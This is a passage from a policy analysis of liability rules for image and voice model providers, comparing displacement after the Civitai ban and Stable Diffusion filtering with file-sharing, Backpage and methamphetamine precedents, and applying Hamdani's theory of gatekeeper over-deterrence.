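Stable Diffusion is a better comparison because the same company changed its policy twice. Stability AI trained version 1 on largely unfiltered web pictures. It filtered out adult content for version 2, released in November 2022, but appears to have included it again for Stable Diffusion XL, released in July 2023. On Civitai, Kamachee and colleagues found 37,075 sexual models derived from version 1, 186 from version 2, and 19,015 from XL.

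Part of that drop occurred because hobbyists hardly used version 2 for anything. Version 1 had 0.49 sexual derivatives for every non-sexual one, and version 2 had 0.20. Those ratios imply about 76,000 non-sexual derivatives of version 1 but only about 930 of version 2. Relative to non-sexual derivatives, sexual ones fell by about 60%. The filter may have caused some of version 2's unpopularity, since one Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned it because it couldn't make sexual pictures.

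The researchers treat version 2 as a success for filtering, though they allow that other changes to the model may have contributed. But the success was limited to that model, because people who wanted sexual pictures could keep using version 1 until XL arrived. In the formula's terms, *b* may have been high while *r* was close to 1, so the total number of abusive pictures may not have fallen at all. If version 1 had never come out, the same filter would probably have prevented much more. A safeguard therefore prevents the most abuse when it is on the first model that makes that kind of abuse easy, and much less when it is on a later model and people can still use the earlier one.

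In the 4chan study, Cui and colleagues collected 41 days of posts from early 2026 on a board where people ask for fakes of real people, and used a commercial detector to estimate which model had made each image and video. It attributed about 43% of the images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of the videos to Wan. These estimates will contain errors, but a rule that covered only hosted services would have a low *s* on this board and would affect few of the people making fakes there.

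### What happened after Civitai banned models of real people

Civitai's ban in May 2025 tests a different gatekeeper, a model host. The site had imposed a narrower ban in August 2024, on bounties for depictions of real people, but Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests persisted.

Civitai lost its card processor in May 2025, and from 23 May customers could no longer buy the site's currency by card, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025), dated 22 May, announced the removal of all models and images of real people, including innocent content. Civitai said it had to do this to continue talks with specialist payment companies. It also cited the TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed that week, and the European Union's AI Act. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would "significantly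 hamper" the making of non-consensual pornography, at least for a time.

Users had begun saving the models before the ban. They organised on the chat service Discord, wrote software to copy models in batches, and uploaded the copies to Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 were there by July. The uploaders gave them names such as "Test model", so a search for an actress's name on Hugging Face would not find them. A separate website matched the original names to the new locations.

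A fairly small share of the models moved within about two months. 404 Media put the number Civitai deleted at 50,000 or more, which would make the share at most 10%. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) had counted 33,804 models of real people on the site, close to Hawkins' figure. That count would make the share about 15%.

That share does not measure the leakage rate, because archivists had good reason to save the most popular models first, and the 5,000 may account for a large part of earlier use. People who had downloaded a model before the ban could also keep using it without visiting either site. Leakage was therefore probably high among existing users. New users had to learn that the archive existed and how to search it, so more of them may have given up.

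Hugging Face could have lowered the leakage rate. *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, reported that a few users seemed to have uploaded much of the archive of celebrity models, so closing their accounts would have removed a lot of it. When Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of links in July, the company deleted some of the models but left those accounts open.

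Other hosts also tightened their rules. Tensor.Art, a rival to Civitai, "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models under the same kind of pressure from payment companies, and 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that creators were running out of easy places to host them. Payment companies serve many hosts, so their demands leave creators fewer places to move to than one host's policy change does.

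The ban also came when models of celebrities were becoming less important. On the 4chan board, 56% of the fakes in early 2026 showed people who were not celebrities, compared with under 5% in earlier research on other sites. Many of the videos were made from a single photograph, a method that requires no adapter for the person shown. Removing every celebrity model from the internet would therefore do little to protect victims who are not celebrities.

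### Nudification sites that lose a supplier

Nudification sites rely heavily on mainstream companies. Indicator's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* found in July 2025 that Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of 85 sites and that Google handled sign-in for 53. If one of these companies withdraws, the sites that use it have to find a replacement or close.

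Operators have prepared for this. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined 28 of the busier sites and identified at least 12 groups of websites that seemed to share an operator. An operator with several sites has a spare address if one goes down. The software they usually use also lets them set up again quickly with a new provider. Patane found 20 Facebook pages advertising ten slightly different addresses that led to identical sites.

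Sites also have several ways to take payment. Some show a familiar card checkout but settle the payment in cryptocurrency, and several accept Telegram Stars, an in-app currency that people can buy through Apple or Google. One site with more than a million monthly visitors recruits people to collect payments through their own accounts on services such as Venmo and Cash App, and advertises earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month.

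These measures show that operators expect to lose suppliers, but not how often closed sites reopen. Traffic figures are a rough substitute for that rate. According to Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year*, ten leading sites received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. Clothoff's main address received 1.98 million, over twice its earlier monthly average. Mr. Deepfakes, a forum, had closed in May, but it mainly distributed finished videos of celebrities, so its closure did not remove a tool for making new ones.

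Suppliers' promises also did not always have much effect. Meta announced a crackdown on nudification ads in June 2025, yet Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* counted more than 25,000 over the year. We can't tell from steady traffic under weak enforcement what would happen if the main suppliers all refused together.

A model developer can cut off a site that sends requests to its hosted model, but not one that runs a downloaded copy. After a cutoff, the site's operator has to find a replacement that performs as well.

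### Small obstacles against one permissive supplier

Kamachee and colleagues reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that safeguards on one model are pointless once a less careful company has released another. Many of the people who make these fakes are minors with little skill, and a small obstacle may stop them. The researchers compare this with online piracy, citing a study which concluded that removing links to pirated works from search results raised lawful sales by 11–14%, even though determined people could still find the pirated copies.

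The comparison with film piracy is helpful but imperfect. A frustrated film pirate can buy the film, but someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no lawful substitute. That person might search harder or give up. The piracy figure also measures extra sales, so it can't be used as a leakage rate.

The opposing argument is that a user needs only one permissive supplier. Suppose each alternative refuses a request with probability *q*, independently of the others. A user who tries *n* of them succeeds at least once with probability 1 − *q*ⁿ. If *q* is 0.9, someone who tries one alternative has a 10% chance of success, and someone who tries ten has a 65% chance. So a market that stops most casual users can still let most determined ones through.

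Once somebody posts the address of a permissive site, readers can go straight to it instead of trying suppliers at random. On 4chan, a person with no technical skill can upload a photograph and ask a more experienced user to make the fake. Cui and colleagues found nearly three times as many requests there for fakes of private individuals as for fakes of celebrities. This weakens the argument that friction reduces misuse, because a few skilled people can do the work for many casual ones. Some friction remains, since a teenager still has to know about the board and be willing to send strangers a picture of someone he knows.

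The leakage rate also depends on what kind of supplier remains. Anyone able to run an open-weight model can use it, and each extra user costs its developer almost nothing. A permissive website has to pay for computing, attract visitors and collect money, so search engines, app stores and payment companies can make it harder to use. If those companies also act, a leakage rate well below one half is plausible for casual users of hosted image services. For people who already run open models at home, and for organised voice fraud, it is safer to assume a rate near 1.

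## What earlier gatekeeper rules show about displacement

Evidence of displacement from image and voice tools covers only a year or two. Courts and governments have been cutting off suppliers in other markets for much longer, and there is some evidence of what users did afterward in three of them: file sharing, online sex advertising and the methamphetamine trade.

### Sony's video recorders and Napster's server

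In a 1984 case about Sony's home video recorders, the US Supreme Court ruled that a manufacturer isn't liable merely because customers can use its product to infringe copyright, as long as the product is capable of substantial lawful uses. Sony had no control over a recorder after it was sold.

Pirated music first spread online through ordinary web pages. The companies that hosted those pages removed songs when record companies complained, and Zittrain judges that the record companies fought the pirates to a stalemate or better. Napster, founded in May 1999, let people share music without a hosting company. Each user's computer sent Napster's central server a list of the songs stored on it. Every search went through that server, which found a computer that had the song. The file then went directly from that computer to the user's, without passing through Napster. By February 2001, Napster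 had more than 80 million registered users.

A federal appeals court treated Napster's software as a product, like a video recorder, but its server as a continuing service. So once record companies identified particular files on the server, Napster had to do everything feasible to block them. Users allegedly renamed songs to get past the filter, and the trial judge kept file transfers off until Napster could get infringement "down to zero". The service eventually closed, and a licensed service that charged for songs took over its name.

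### File sharing without an operator

Napster's replacement was available before the appeals court ruled. In March 2000 two programmers at Nullsoft, which America Online had recently bought, released a program called Gnutella. A Gnutella search passes from one user's computer to the next, so there is no central server for a court to close. America Online withdrew the program a day later, citing legal concerns. Within a week other programmers had reverse-engineered it and released their own versions.

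Grokster distributed a similar program. Record and film companies sued it in 2001, and two courts ruled in its favour because it sold a product and ran no service. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed in 2005, holding that a company is liable if it distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright". Grokster had tried to attract former Napster users, earned money from advertising in the program and made no attempt to filter out pirated files, although the lack of a filter would not have been enough by itself to make it liable.

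Grokster closed, but its software kept working for people who already had it, and anyone else could download a near-identical program elsewhere. Zittrain calls the decision's practical effect on infringement "negligible".

That judgement rests on little data. He cites the head of BigChampagne, which tracked file sharing, who said in 2005 that the number of people logging on had risen steadily. Some surveys suggested a slowdown in 2003, when the record industry began suing individual users, so the one possible decline coincided with penalties on users rather than on software makers. These figures measure the number of people, not the number of songs pirated. Fast home internet connections were also spreading, so file sharing might have grown even more without the lawsuits.

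Researchers have studied later actions against piracy websites more carefully, with mixed results. Zeng, Smith and Danaher review several of these studies in *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*. Some found that disrupting major sites or removing their content reduced piracy and increased legal sales. Others found that suppliers and users moved to other sites and that total piracy barely changed.

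The lawsuits did clearly change how people built the software. Napster was liable because it could see and block individual files, so developers designed the next programs to give no one that ability. One of Napster's founders had already written of "the need to remain ignorant of users' real names". Defamation law had created a similar incentive in 1995, when a court held the online service Prodigy to a publisher's standard because it screened its message boards. The court acknowledged that Prodigy might respond by screening less.

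A liability rule for image models could have the same result if it covered hosted services and exempted open-weight releases. A developer could then avoid the duty to check requests by publishing the weights and letting other people run the model. This would usually mean giving up income, since a hosted service can charge for every picture, so the switch would be less attractive to a large company than to a small one with few paying customers.

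### Why the courts left the software alone

Another federal appeals court had gone further in a 2003 case about Aimster, a service much like Napster. It suggested weighing the cost of redesigning a product against the infringement a new design would prevent. Under that test, a court could in principle have asked Sony to sell recorders without a fast-forward button, or even without a record button.

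The Supreme Court did not adopt the test in *Grokster*, and Zittrain thinks it was right not to. He places the decision in a ten-year pattern of deliberate restraint. Courts and Congress asked companies to act against misuse where the companies already monitored their users or easily could, but declined to tell programmers how to design their software.

His main reason is that the maker of an adaptable tool can't predict what people will do with it. If courts could blame the design afterwards, a single programmer might have to pay for an entire industry's piracy. Large companies could negotiate with copyright owners or afford the lawsuits, and anonymous amateurs could ignore the law. Those in between, who want to obey the law but can't afford to defend themselves, would stop work. His example is LOCKSS, a system that lets libraries preserve documents by keeping copies on one another's computers.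 Its academic sponsors would not have risked a finding that they were helping pirates.

Zittrain also considered what would happen once lawsuits against software makers stopped working. Operating systems and security programs can update themselves, and some can disable other software on the same computer, so a court could order their makers to disable an unlawful program wherever it was installed. The same method could in principle remove downloaded image models. He opposed such orders because they would make it too easy to turn a brief panic into a permanent restriction, and because users might start avoiding software that updates itself.

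Some of this argument applies to image models. A hobbyist who publishes a small model is in much the same position as Zittrain's amateur programmer. But Zittrain was writing about copyright, and he relied partly on the absence of physical injury and on the view that copying is wrong mainly because the law prohibits it. He expected lawmakers to be more insistent about more serious wrongs, and sexual images of children are among the most serious.

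The courts' restraint also limits what a legislator can learn from the file-sharing record. American courts closed central services and punished companies that advertised piracy, but they never required developers of decentralised software to build in safeguards. The growth of file sharing after *Napster* therefore shows how quickly users replaced a service, but provides little evidence of how well a design duty would have worked.

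### Craigslist, Backpage and FOSTA

Online sex advertising moved to a new site before Congress passed any law about it. In 2010 the classified-ad site Craigslist closed its adult section under pressure from 17 state attorneys general, and buyers and sellers shifted to a rival, Backpage. In the months before it closed, Backpage received roughly 140,000 new sex ads a day in the United States. Some advertised people whom traffickers had forced into prostitution, including children. Courts repeatedly held that Section 230 protected the site.

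Congress removed part of that protection in 2018 with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, or FOSTA. The law makes it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. An operator who also promotes the prostitution of five or more people, or recklessly contributes to sex trafficking, faces up to 25 years in prison. People injured by either of these more serious offences can sue.

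Craigslist removed its personals section on 23 March, two days after Congress passed FOSTA. Federal authorities seized Backpage on 6 April, using money-laundering charges rather than the new law, and the president signed FOSTA five days later. *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a review by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), concluded that nobody can separate the effects of the seizure from those of the law because the two came so close together.

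Zeng and colleagues measured how much of the advertising came back. For each of 153 cities, they counted the sex ads per 100,000 residents on the two sites before the sites closed. If the closures mattered, the cities that had used those sites most should have changed most afterwards. Because this method compares changes, permanent differences between cities, such as Las Vegas attracting more tourists than most, don't distort the result.

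By the seventh month, each ad that had disappeared from Craigslist or Backpage had led to about 0.73 extra ads on other sites, a leakage rate of about 73%. For example, a city with 6,000 monthly ads on the closed sites would have gained about 730 more ads elsewhere than a city of the same size with 5,000. The leakage rate was still rising when the data ended in October 2018.

Buyers also returned. Visits to ten leading sites fell sharply, recovered to about half their earlier level within a month, and reached 64% of it after six months. The true recovery in visits was probably larger because smaller sites also gained visitors. The count of ads, however, could overstate the recovery, since sellers may have posted the same ad on several sites once no single site dominated the market.

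### What happened to trafficking, safety and investigations

Supporters of the closures hoped for less trafficking, while critics feared more violence. The critics had some evidence from an earlier study, which linked the arrival of Craigslist's sex ads to a 10–17% fall in killings of women. The study attributed the fall to women being able to screen clients online and work indoors. Zeng and colleagues found no statistically significant changes in crime. The table gives their estimates, with 95% ranges calculated from the standard errors they report.

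| Outcome | Estimated change after the closures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Reported sex trafficking cases | −2.5% | −33% to +28% |
| Prostitution arrests | +5.7% | −1% to +13% |
| Killings of women | −1.6% | −23% to +20% |
| Reported rapes | +2.0% | −4% to +8% |

The ranges for trafficking and killings are too wide to show that the closures had no effect, since they include both substantial improvement and substantial deterioration. Arrests and trafficking reports also depend on how hard the police are looking, and the crime figures cover all women, of whom sex workers are a small minority. The most reliable finding is that the advertising moved. That would be expected to leave crime without a clear change, but the data don't prove that the move is the reason.

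Goldman (2022), in *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One*, treats the published version of the study as evidence against the law and stresses that the ads moved mainly to offshore sites. The study itself, however, evaluates only the loss of two websites and explicitly leaves open FOSTA's overall effect, including that of victims' new right to sue.

GAO found that the move abroad made investigations harder. Operators moved their servers, web hosting and domain registrations overseas, mainly to Europe and often to countries where prostitution is legal. Investigators knew how to use Backpage, and it had generally answered legal requests for information. Foreign operators may ignore such requests, and formal assistance from another government can take months or years. The FBI wrote in a 2019 document that its ability to identify and locate victims and traffickers had decreased significantly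 after the seizure. An ad that moved could therefore do more harm than the original, because the police were less likely to find the person in it.

The replacement sites were also worse for their customers. After Backpage closed, spam and scams increased on the advertising sites, perhaps because the new operators couldn't afford staff to screen ads as Backpage had. Some buyers moved to boards where customers review sex workers and to "sugar dating" sites, which arrange paid relationships. A count of ads doesn't show how much harder it became to use the sites, but that difficulty may have discouraged some buyers, which would help explain why traffic recovered only partly.

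Prosecutors hardly used FOSTA. GAO found at least 11 federal criminal cases against people who ran such sites between 2014 and 2020, most of them under older racketeering and money-laundering statutes. By March 2021 only one case had used FOSTA's more serious offence, and no court had awarded a victim damages under it. Craigslist's withdrawal suggests that the threat of liability was enough to change how a cautious American company behaved. The companies that replaced it had organised their businesses so that they faced a much weaker threat.

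Some people who work against trafficking draw the opposite lesson from the rebound. *The Challenges of Illicit Ad Sites* (2022) argues that closing more sites would greatly disrupt communication between traffickers and buyers, and blames the web hosts, domain registrars and payment companies that keep the sites running. The Backpage evidence shows what happened when two large sites closed and dozens of others stayed open. That is a much weaker intervention than sustained pressure on all of them, so the evidence doesn't refute this argument.

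### The methamphetamine shortage of 1995

Methamphetamine makers need a precursor, a chemical they can turn into the drug. In the early 1990s many used ephedrine, an ingredient of cold and cough remedies, and they could buy ephedrine tablets by mail order. According to a U.S. Department of Justice account, a 1993 law closed the loophole for these tablets and required importers, exporters and distributors of the most important chemicals to register with the Drug Enforcement Administration. The law left tablets of pseudoephedrine, a close relative of ephedrine, unregulated.

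In mid-1995 the government shut down two large precursor suppliers. In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) used Californian data to track what happened next.

| Measure | Change after the closures | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Tripled | Back to its original level within 4 months |
| Purity | Fell from 90% to 20% | Close to its earlier level within 18 months |
| Amphetamine-related hospital admissions | Fell 50% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |
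| Admissions for drug treatment | Fell 35% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |
| Felony methamphetamine arrests | Fell 50% | Close to their earlier level within 18 months |

Methamphetamine use among arrestees also fell by 55%, but there was no evidence of a substantial reduction in property or violent crime.

A temporary effect can still be valuable. If hospital admissions fell by half and then steadily returned to their earlier level over 18 months, the closures prevented about four and a half months' worth of admissions. That is a large benefit from action against two companies, even though the drug trade ended up roughly where it had started.

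The two closures may not have caused the shortage alone. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, which summarises an investigation by the *Oregonian* newspaper, points to an international campaign at the same time. Only nine factories in the world made ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, and in the 18 months ending in 1995 the authorities blocked or seized about 200 tons. If the campaign contributed, the shortage resulted from pressure at several points in the supply chain, and closing two distributors alone might have achieved less.

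According to a Drug Enforcement Administration paper summarised by the Office of Justice Programs, producers then turned to substitute precursors and diverted shipments from other distributors at home and abroad. Pseudoephedrine was an obvious substitute because the 1993 law did not cover the tablets.

Later controls had a similar history. Many American states restricted over-the-counter sales of cold medicines. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) estimates that this reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories in a state by 36%, but finds no evidence that consumption changed. Small American laboratories could close without much effect on users, probably because the drug was also arriving in bulk from Mexico.

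Mexico introduced its own controls, and producers there switched to a method that starts from phenyl-2-propanone (P2P) and needs no ephedrine. A U.S. Department of Justice report describes an upsurge in Mexican production after the switch. According to *The influence of transformations in supply on methamphetamine initiation*, most of the methamphetamine available in the United States by 2010 was made with this method, which allowed production on a larger scale and at higher purity. The public health researcher Wagner (2025) told the US Sentencing Commission that the drug on American streets is now more than 90% pure, about the same as before the 1995 shortage.

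### What makes an effect last

Having few suppliers makes enforcement easier, but it doesn't make the result permanent. Even with only nine factories, the shortage lasted no more than 18 months because producers could use a different chemical. Midgette and Reuter (2024) list the wide array of substitute precursors among the reasons synthetic drugs are hard to police. How long the result lasts therefore depends on how many adequate substitutes exist, including ones nobody uses yet. For open-weight image models, the substitutes include every older model still in circulation.

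The New Republic's *A Rare Evidence-based Dispatch From The Drug War* contrasts the Californian episode with a heroin shortage in Australia, where geography helped cut off supply. Heroin has to cross the sea to reach Australia, but software faces no comparable barrier, so a national rule for open-weight models lacks that advantage.

How quickly a substitute appears depends on what a new supplier needs. Gnutella's imitators needed programming skill and a few days. A new sex-advertising site also has to build up advertisers and buyers together, because each group comes for the other. That may be why the ads took months to come back. A nudification site works equally well with few customers or many, and its operator can copy an existing model. Replacement after a closure could therefore be faster than the Backpage figures suggest.

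Training a new general-purpose image model is much more expensive than writing a file-sharing program or copying a website. If every developer able to train one withheld a new capability, amateurs would have trouble supplying it themselves. This is the best reason to expect rules that apply before a release to achieve more than the file-sharing record suggests. Once one developer publishes the weights, though, others can use the model without paying to train it.

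The methamphetamine comparison is weakest for models that people have already downloaded. A laboratory uses up its ephedrine with every batch, so when a supplier closes, its existing customers soon have to stop unless they find another source. A downloaded model is never used up, so its owner can keep making pictures after the developer withdraws it, and can give a perfect copy to anyone. The sudden halving of hospital admissions in 1995 is therefore a poor guide to what withdrawing an open-weight model would do.

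The same study is a better guide to hosted models. Each picture uses computing time on the provider's machines, so a user who loses access has no reserve supply. A large provider's refusal could therefore reduce misuse immediately, as the closures did in 1995, until users found a substitute. Finding one might take an evening for still images, but could take longer for voice or video if the remaining services are noticeably worse.

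File-sharing software is the closest precedent for an open-weight release because it can be copied just as model weights can, but enforcement would probably be harder for open weights. Gnutella worked only while other people stayed connected and shared their songs, so lawsuits against individual users could thin out the network and make the program less useful to everyone else. A person who runs an image model at home doesn't depend on other users in that way.

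The comparison with Backpage is less affected by the difference between things that can be copied and things that get used up. Backpage's main asset was its audience, which scattered when the site closed and gradually gathered again elsewhere. Model hosts such as Civitai could also lose their audience, so the comparison is useful for them. But users of a model host can keep its files, as Civitai's did, while Backpage's advertisers had to attract their customers again on a new site.

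The people in these markets also had reasons to put up with considerable inconvenience. Many sellers on Backpage depended on the ads for their income, traffickers and drug producers were running a business, and some methamphetamine users were addicted. Organised voice fraudsters have a similar incentive to persist, but a schoolboy with a picture of a classmate does not, so a leakage rate of 73% may be too high an estimate for users like him.

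The effect of enforcement may also depend on whether it removes a marketplace or its suppliers. Zeng and colleagues cite research on hidden websites where people sell illegal drugs. Closing Silk Road, once the most prominent of these sites, left the markets more dispersed, and a study of other closures found little lasting effect on sales. But another study found that action against individual sellers reduced later sales on the sites where they traded, without a matching increase elsewhere. Models that depict real people also come from a fairly small number of uploaders, so pursuing the most active ones might reduce the supply of new models for longer than closing one website would.

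## How much lawful use would be lost

A developer that blocks abusive pictures will also refuse some lawful ones. These refusals harm users more than the developer, so a developer that fears liability may refuse far more than it should.

### Why full liability makes a gatekeeper too cautious

Economists often favour strict liability for people who cause harm themselves. A factory owner who pays for all the damage from her smoke and keeps all the profit from her goods has good reason to balance the two well. Hamdani (2002), in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs*, argues that this reasoning fails for gatekeepers, who would pay for all the harm their users do but receive only part of the value of lawful use. According to his *incentive-divergence thesis*, this gap leads gatekeepers to block too much, and liability rules should depend on how wide the gap is in each market.

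Hamdani was writing about internet companies and other providers of internet access. In April 2000 the band Metallica sued Yale University because students were using Napster on its network, and Yale immediately blocked the service. That reduced the university's legal risk, but the students lost any lawful use they had made of Napster.

His numerical example is a website that displays photographs. Each photograph is worth 200, and one in ten infringes copyright, which does 1,000 of harm. Two filters are available. Filter A removes 50% of the infringing photographs and no lawful ones. Filter B removes 60% of the infringing photographs but also 10% of the lawful ones. The table shows the average cost per photograph.

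| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Running the filter | 20 | 20 |
| Damages for infringing photographs it misses | 50 | 40 |
| Value of the photographs it removes | 10 | 30 |
| Total for an owner who hosts her own site | 80 | 90 |
| Total for a company that hosts it for a fixed fee | 70 | 60 |

For every 100 photographs, filter B catches one more infringement than filter A and removes nine lawful photographs. An owner who hosts her own site chooses A, which is also better for society. A hosting company chooses B because it collects the same fee however many photographs the filter removes.

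### The sums for a generated picture

The same reasoning applies to a hosted image model. Suppose, for illustration, that a picture is worth $2 to society, that the provider earns $0.05 of this, and that an abusive picture does $10,000 of harm. A provider that has to pay for the full harm will refuse a request when the expected damages exceed its $0.05, which happens when the risk of abuse is above 0.05 ÷ 10,000, or 5 in a million. But a refusal costs society the whole $2, so refusing is worthwhile only when the risk is above 2 ÷ 10,000, or 200 in a million.

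The provider therefore refuses many requests that it should accept. If 100,000 requests carry an average risk of 50 in a million, refusing them all prevents five abusive pictures, or $50,000 of harm, and destroys $200,000 of value. The provider will still refuse them, because it gives up only $5,000 in revenue to avoid $50,000 in damages.

A smaller penalty can correct this. The provider receives one fortieth of the picture's value, so the penalty can be set at one fortieth of the harm, which is $250. The provider then refuses only when the risk is above 0.05 ÷ 250, or 200 in a million.

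These thresholds assume that refused users have nowhere else to go. If 60% of refused abusers succeed with another supplier, a refusal prevents only $4,000 of harm for each abusive picture it blocks. If only 20% of refused lawful users find a substitute, $1.60 of value is still lost for each lawful picture blocked. The threshold then rises to 400 in a million, because refused lawful users are more likely to give up than refused abusers. If lawful users switched as readily as abusers, it would return to 200.

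### Why a flat subscription defeats the smaller penalty

The smaller penalty works only if the provider loses money when it refuses a picture. A subscriber who pays $10 a month and makes 200 pictures brings in an average of five cents per picture, but the provider still collects the full $10 if it refuses the last one, and it saves some computing time.

| Provider's gain from one more picture | Penalty for an abusive picture | Risk above which it refuses |
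|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | $10,000 | 5 in a million |
| $0.05 | $250 | 200 in a million |
| $0 | $250 | Any risk at all |
| $0 | $1 | Any risk at all |

A provider can't refuse everything because its subscribers would leave, and Hamdani accepts that this limits refusals. Suppose each wrongful refusal adds one in a thousand to the chance that a subscriber cancels, and a subscriber is worth $50 in future profit. Each wrongful refusal then costs the provider five cents, and a penalty of $250 gives the right threshold. But if the added chance is one in ten thousand, the same penalty leads the provider to refuse every request with a risk above 20 in a million. To choose the penalty, a court would have to know how likely a company's customers are to cancel after a wrongful refusal.

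Grok's image tool on X has had this problem under both the free daily limits that Bloomberg describes and the subscription that replaced them, because users don't pay per picture under either system. A developer that charges other businesses per picture does lose a sale with every refusal, so the same company may have a stronger incentive to avoid mistaken refusals in its business service than in its consumer app.

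Hamdani gives an auction site, which takes a percentage of each sale, as an example of a better arrangement. In his photograph example, a hosting company that received 10% of each picture's value would choose the better filter at any penalty below 200, which is a fifth of the harm.

### Whether competition corrects the mistake

Some economists would reply that the market solves this problem, because customers will leave a service that refuses too much. In the photograph example, replacing filter B with filter A is worth 20 to the website's owner and costs the hosting company 10. She could pay the company 15 to switch, and both would be better off.

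Hamdani agrees that both sides would want this bargain, but he doubts that they can usually make it. A customer can see that a photograph is gone without knowing what rule the company applied, so she can't easily tell whether the company is keeping its promise. Sometimes she can't even see that something was removed. For several months, Microsoft's Hotmail blocked outgoing messages to companies it associated with spam before its users found out that the blocking was deliberate.

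A company that advertises light policing also takes a risk. Plaintiffs can quote the advertisement in court, and it may attract people who want to break the law. Their misconduct raises the company's liability costs and therefore its fees, which drives honest customers towards stricter services.

Customers may also care more about a service's other features than about what it blocks. Students don't choose a university for its internet filter, and a survey of 50 universities in 2000 found that 34% blocked Napster. Many people pay for a chatbot mainly for writing and answering questions, and they are unlikely to cancel because it occasionally refuses to make a picture. A photography studio that gets twenty refusals a day is more likely to try a competitor.

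Hamdani also rejects the opposite view, that courts should hold third parties liable only for material a court has already found unlawful. Such a rule would protect lawful use even in markets where competition or profit-sharing already protects it reasonably well, and it would lose much of liability's preventive effect. He argues that the size of the problem differs between services, so a single rule will be too strict for some or too lenient for others.

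Competition can also reward a company for blocking too little, as Grok's growth in January 2026 suggests. Some customers who leave over refusals wanted abusive pictures, so a company that responds to all of them may not block the right amount.

### When liability raises the price

A provider that can't tell law-abiding customers from wrongdoers may charge all of them more to cover the risk of liability. Hamdani (2003) warns in *Gatekeeper Liability* that the higher price may drive out only the law-abiding ones.

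For example, a voice-cloning service might have 1,000 customers, one of whom is a fraudster who will steal $20,000. Full liability adds $20 to the cost of serving each customer, which the service passes on in its price. The fraudster will pay that, but a student making a podcast may not. If half the customers leave and the fraudster stays, the added cost rises to $40 each, and more honest customers leave.

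The effect of a higher price depends on who the wrongdoers are. A schoolboy with no payment card may give up before a podcaster with a lawful use does, so charging more could deter some abuse of image tools. Liability also gives the provider a reason to monitor its customers, and Hamdani weighs that benefit against the damage to the market.

### What American employers did after 1986

The best measurements of this kind of over-deterrence come from immigration law. The Immigration Reform and Control Act of 1986 made American employers gatekeepers by requiring them to check that every new employee was allowed to work and penalizing them for knowingly hiring someone who wasn't. Congress expected some employers to avoid hiring anyone who looked foreign, so the law also prohibited those with four or more workers from discriminating by national origin or citizenship.

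Many did so anyway. For *Immigration Reform* (1990), GAO surveyed more than 9,400 employers, a sample representing about 4.6 million, and asked what they had started doing because of the law.

| Practice that employers said they had begun | Estimated number |
|---|---|
| Not hiring applicants whose foreign appearance or accent made them suspicious | 227,000 |
| Checking documents only for people who looked or sounded foreign | 346,000 |
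| At least one of these two practices | 461,000 (10%) |
| Neither of these, but hiring only people born in the United States or rejecting temporary work documents | 430,000 (9%) |
| Any of these practices | 891,000 (19%) |

GAO also sent pairs of applicants with closely matched qualifications to 360 employers in Chicago and San Diego. Each pair had one Hispanic applicant with a foreign appearance and accent and one Anglo applicant without an accent. The Hispanic applicants were three times as likely to be treated unfavourably, and the Anglo applicants received 52% more job offers.

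The paired test shows serious discrimination but not how much of it the law caused. GAO had no sensitive measure of discrimination from before 1986 and no comparison group of employers outside the law. The link to the law therefore rests on employers' survey answers, and some employers may have blamed the law for practices they would have adopted anyway. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights had already concluded in 1989 that the sanctions were leading many employers to discriminate.

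Nobody counted the eligible workers who lost jobs. GAO's 1988 survey found biased hiring practices among 528,000 employers, or 16% of those who knew about the law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Biased Hiring Practices Told by Employers*. The Los Angeles Times' *500,000 Firms Held Biased Under Immigration Law* reports that GAO did not call this a pattern of discrimination then, because it didn't know how many authorised workers the practices had affected. GAO still didn't know in 1990, but it reasoned that many eligible applicants had probably suffered, because the employers who admitted to national-origin discrimination had hired 2.9 million people in 1988.

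The results fit Hamdani's theory fairly well. An employer with several good applicants loses little by rejecting one of them, while the person it rejects loses a job. The penalties were also modest, averaging about $430 per violation. By September 1989 the immigration service had assessed about $17 million for roughly 39,500 violations, most of them incomplete paperwork. These low fines did not prevent the discrimination, just as a low penalty would not stop a subscription service from refusing too much.

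GAO blamed the checking system for much of the problem. Applicants could prove their status with any of 17 documents, forgeries were common, and many employers didn't understand the rules. About 78% of employers wanted a simpler or better system. An image company with a vague duty to prevent "harmful" pictures would face similar uncertainty. A clear test for what it must refuse should reduce wrongful refusals, even if the penalty stays the same.

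### Closed bank accounts and copyright notices

Banks also have to guard against money laundering by their customers. Huang argues that a large bank may turn away a suspected launderer who then moves to a smaller money-service business, so the refusal moves the crime without deterring it. Undocumented customers whom banks reject may have no good alternative, and Huang links the lack of banking to poverty. The same precaution can therefore leave many criminals free to continue elsewhere while seriously harming honest people.

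Small accounts are the most at risk of closure. If an account earns a bank $50 a year and properly checking the customer's income would cost $200, the bank saves money by closing the account without checking. This explains why banks would close too many accounts, but a legislator would still need to know how many of the closed accounts belonged to honest customers.

Some losses fall on people who never dealt with the gatekeeper. Huang's example is an employer who rejects former offenders to avoid liability for what they might do at work. If some of them return to crime because they can't find jobs, their crimes harm their neighbours.

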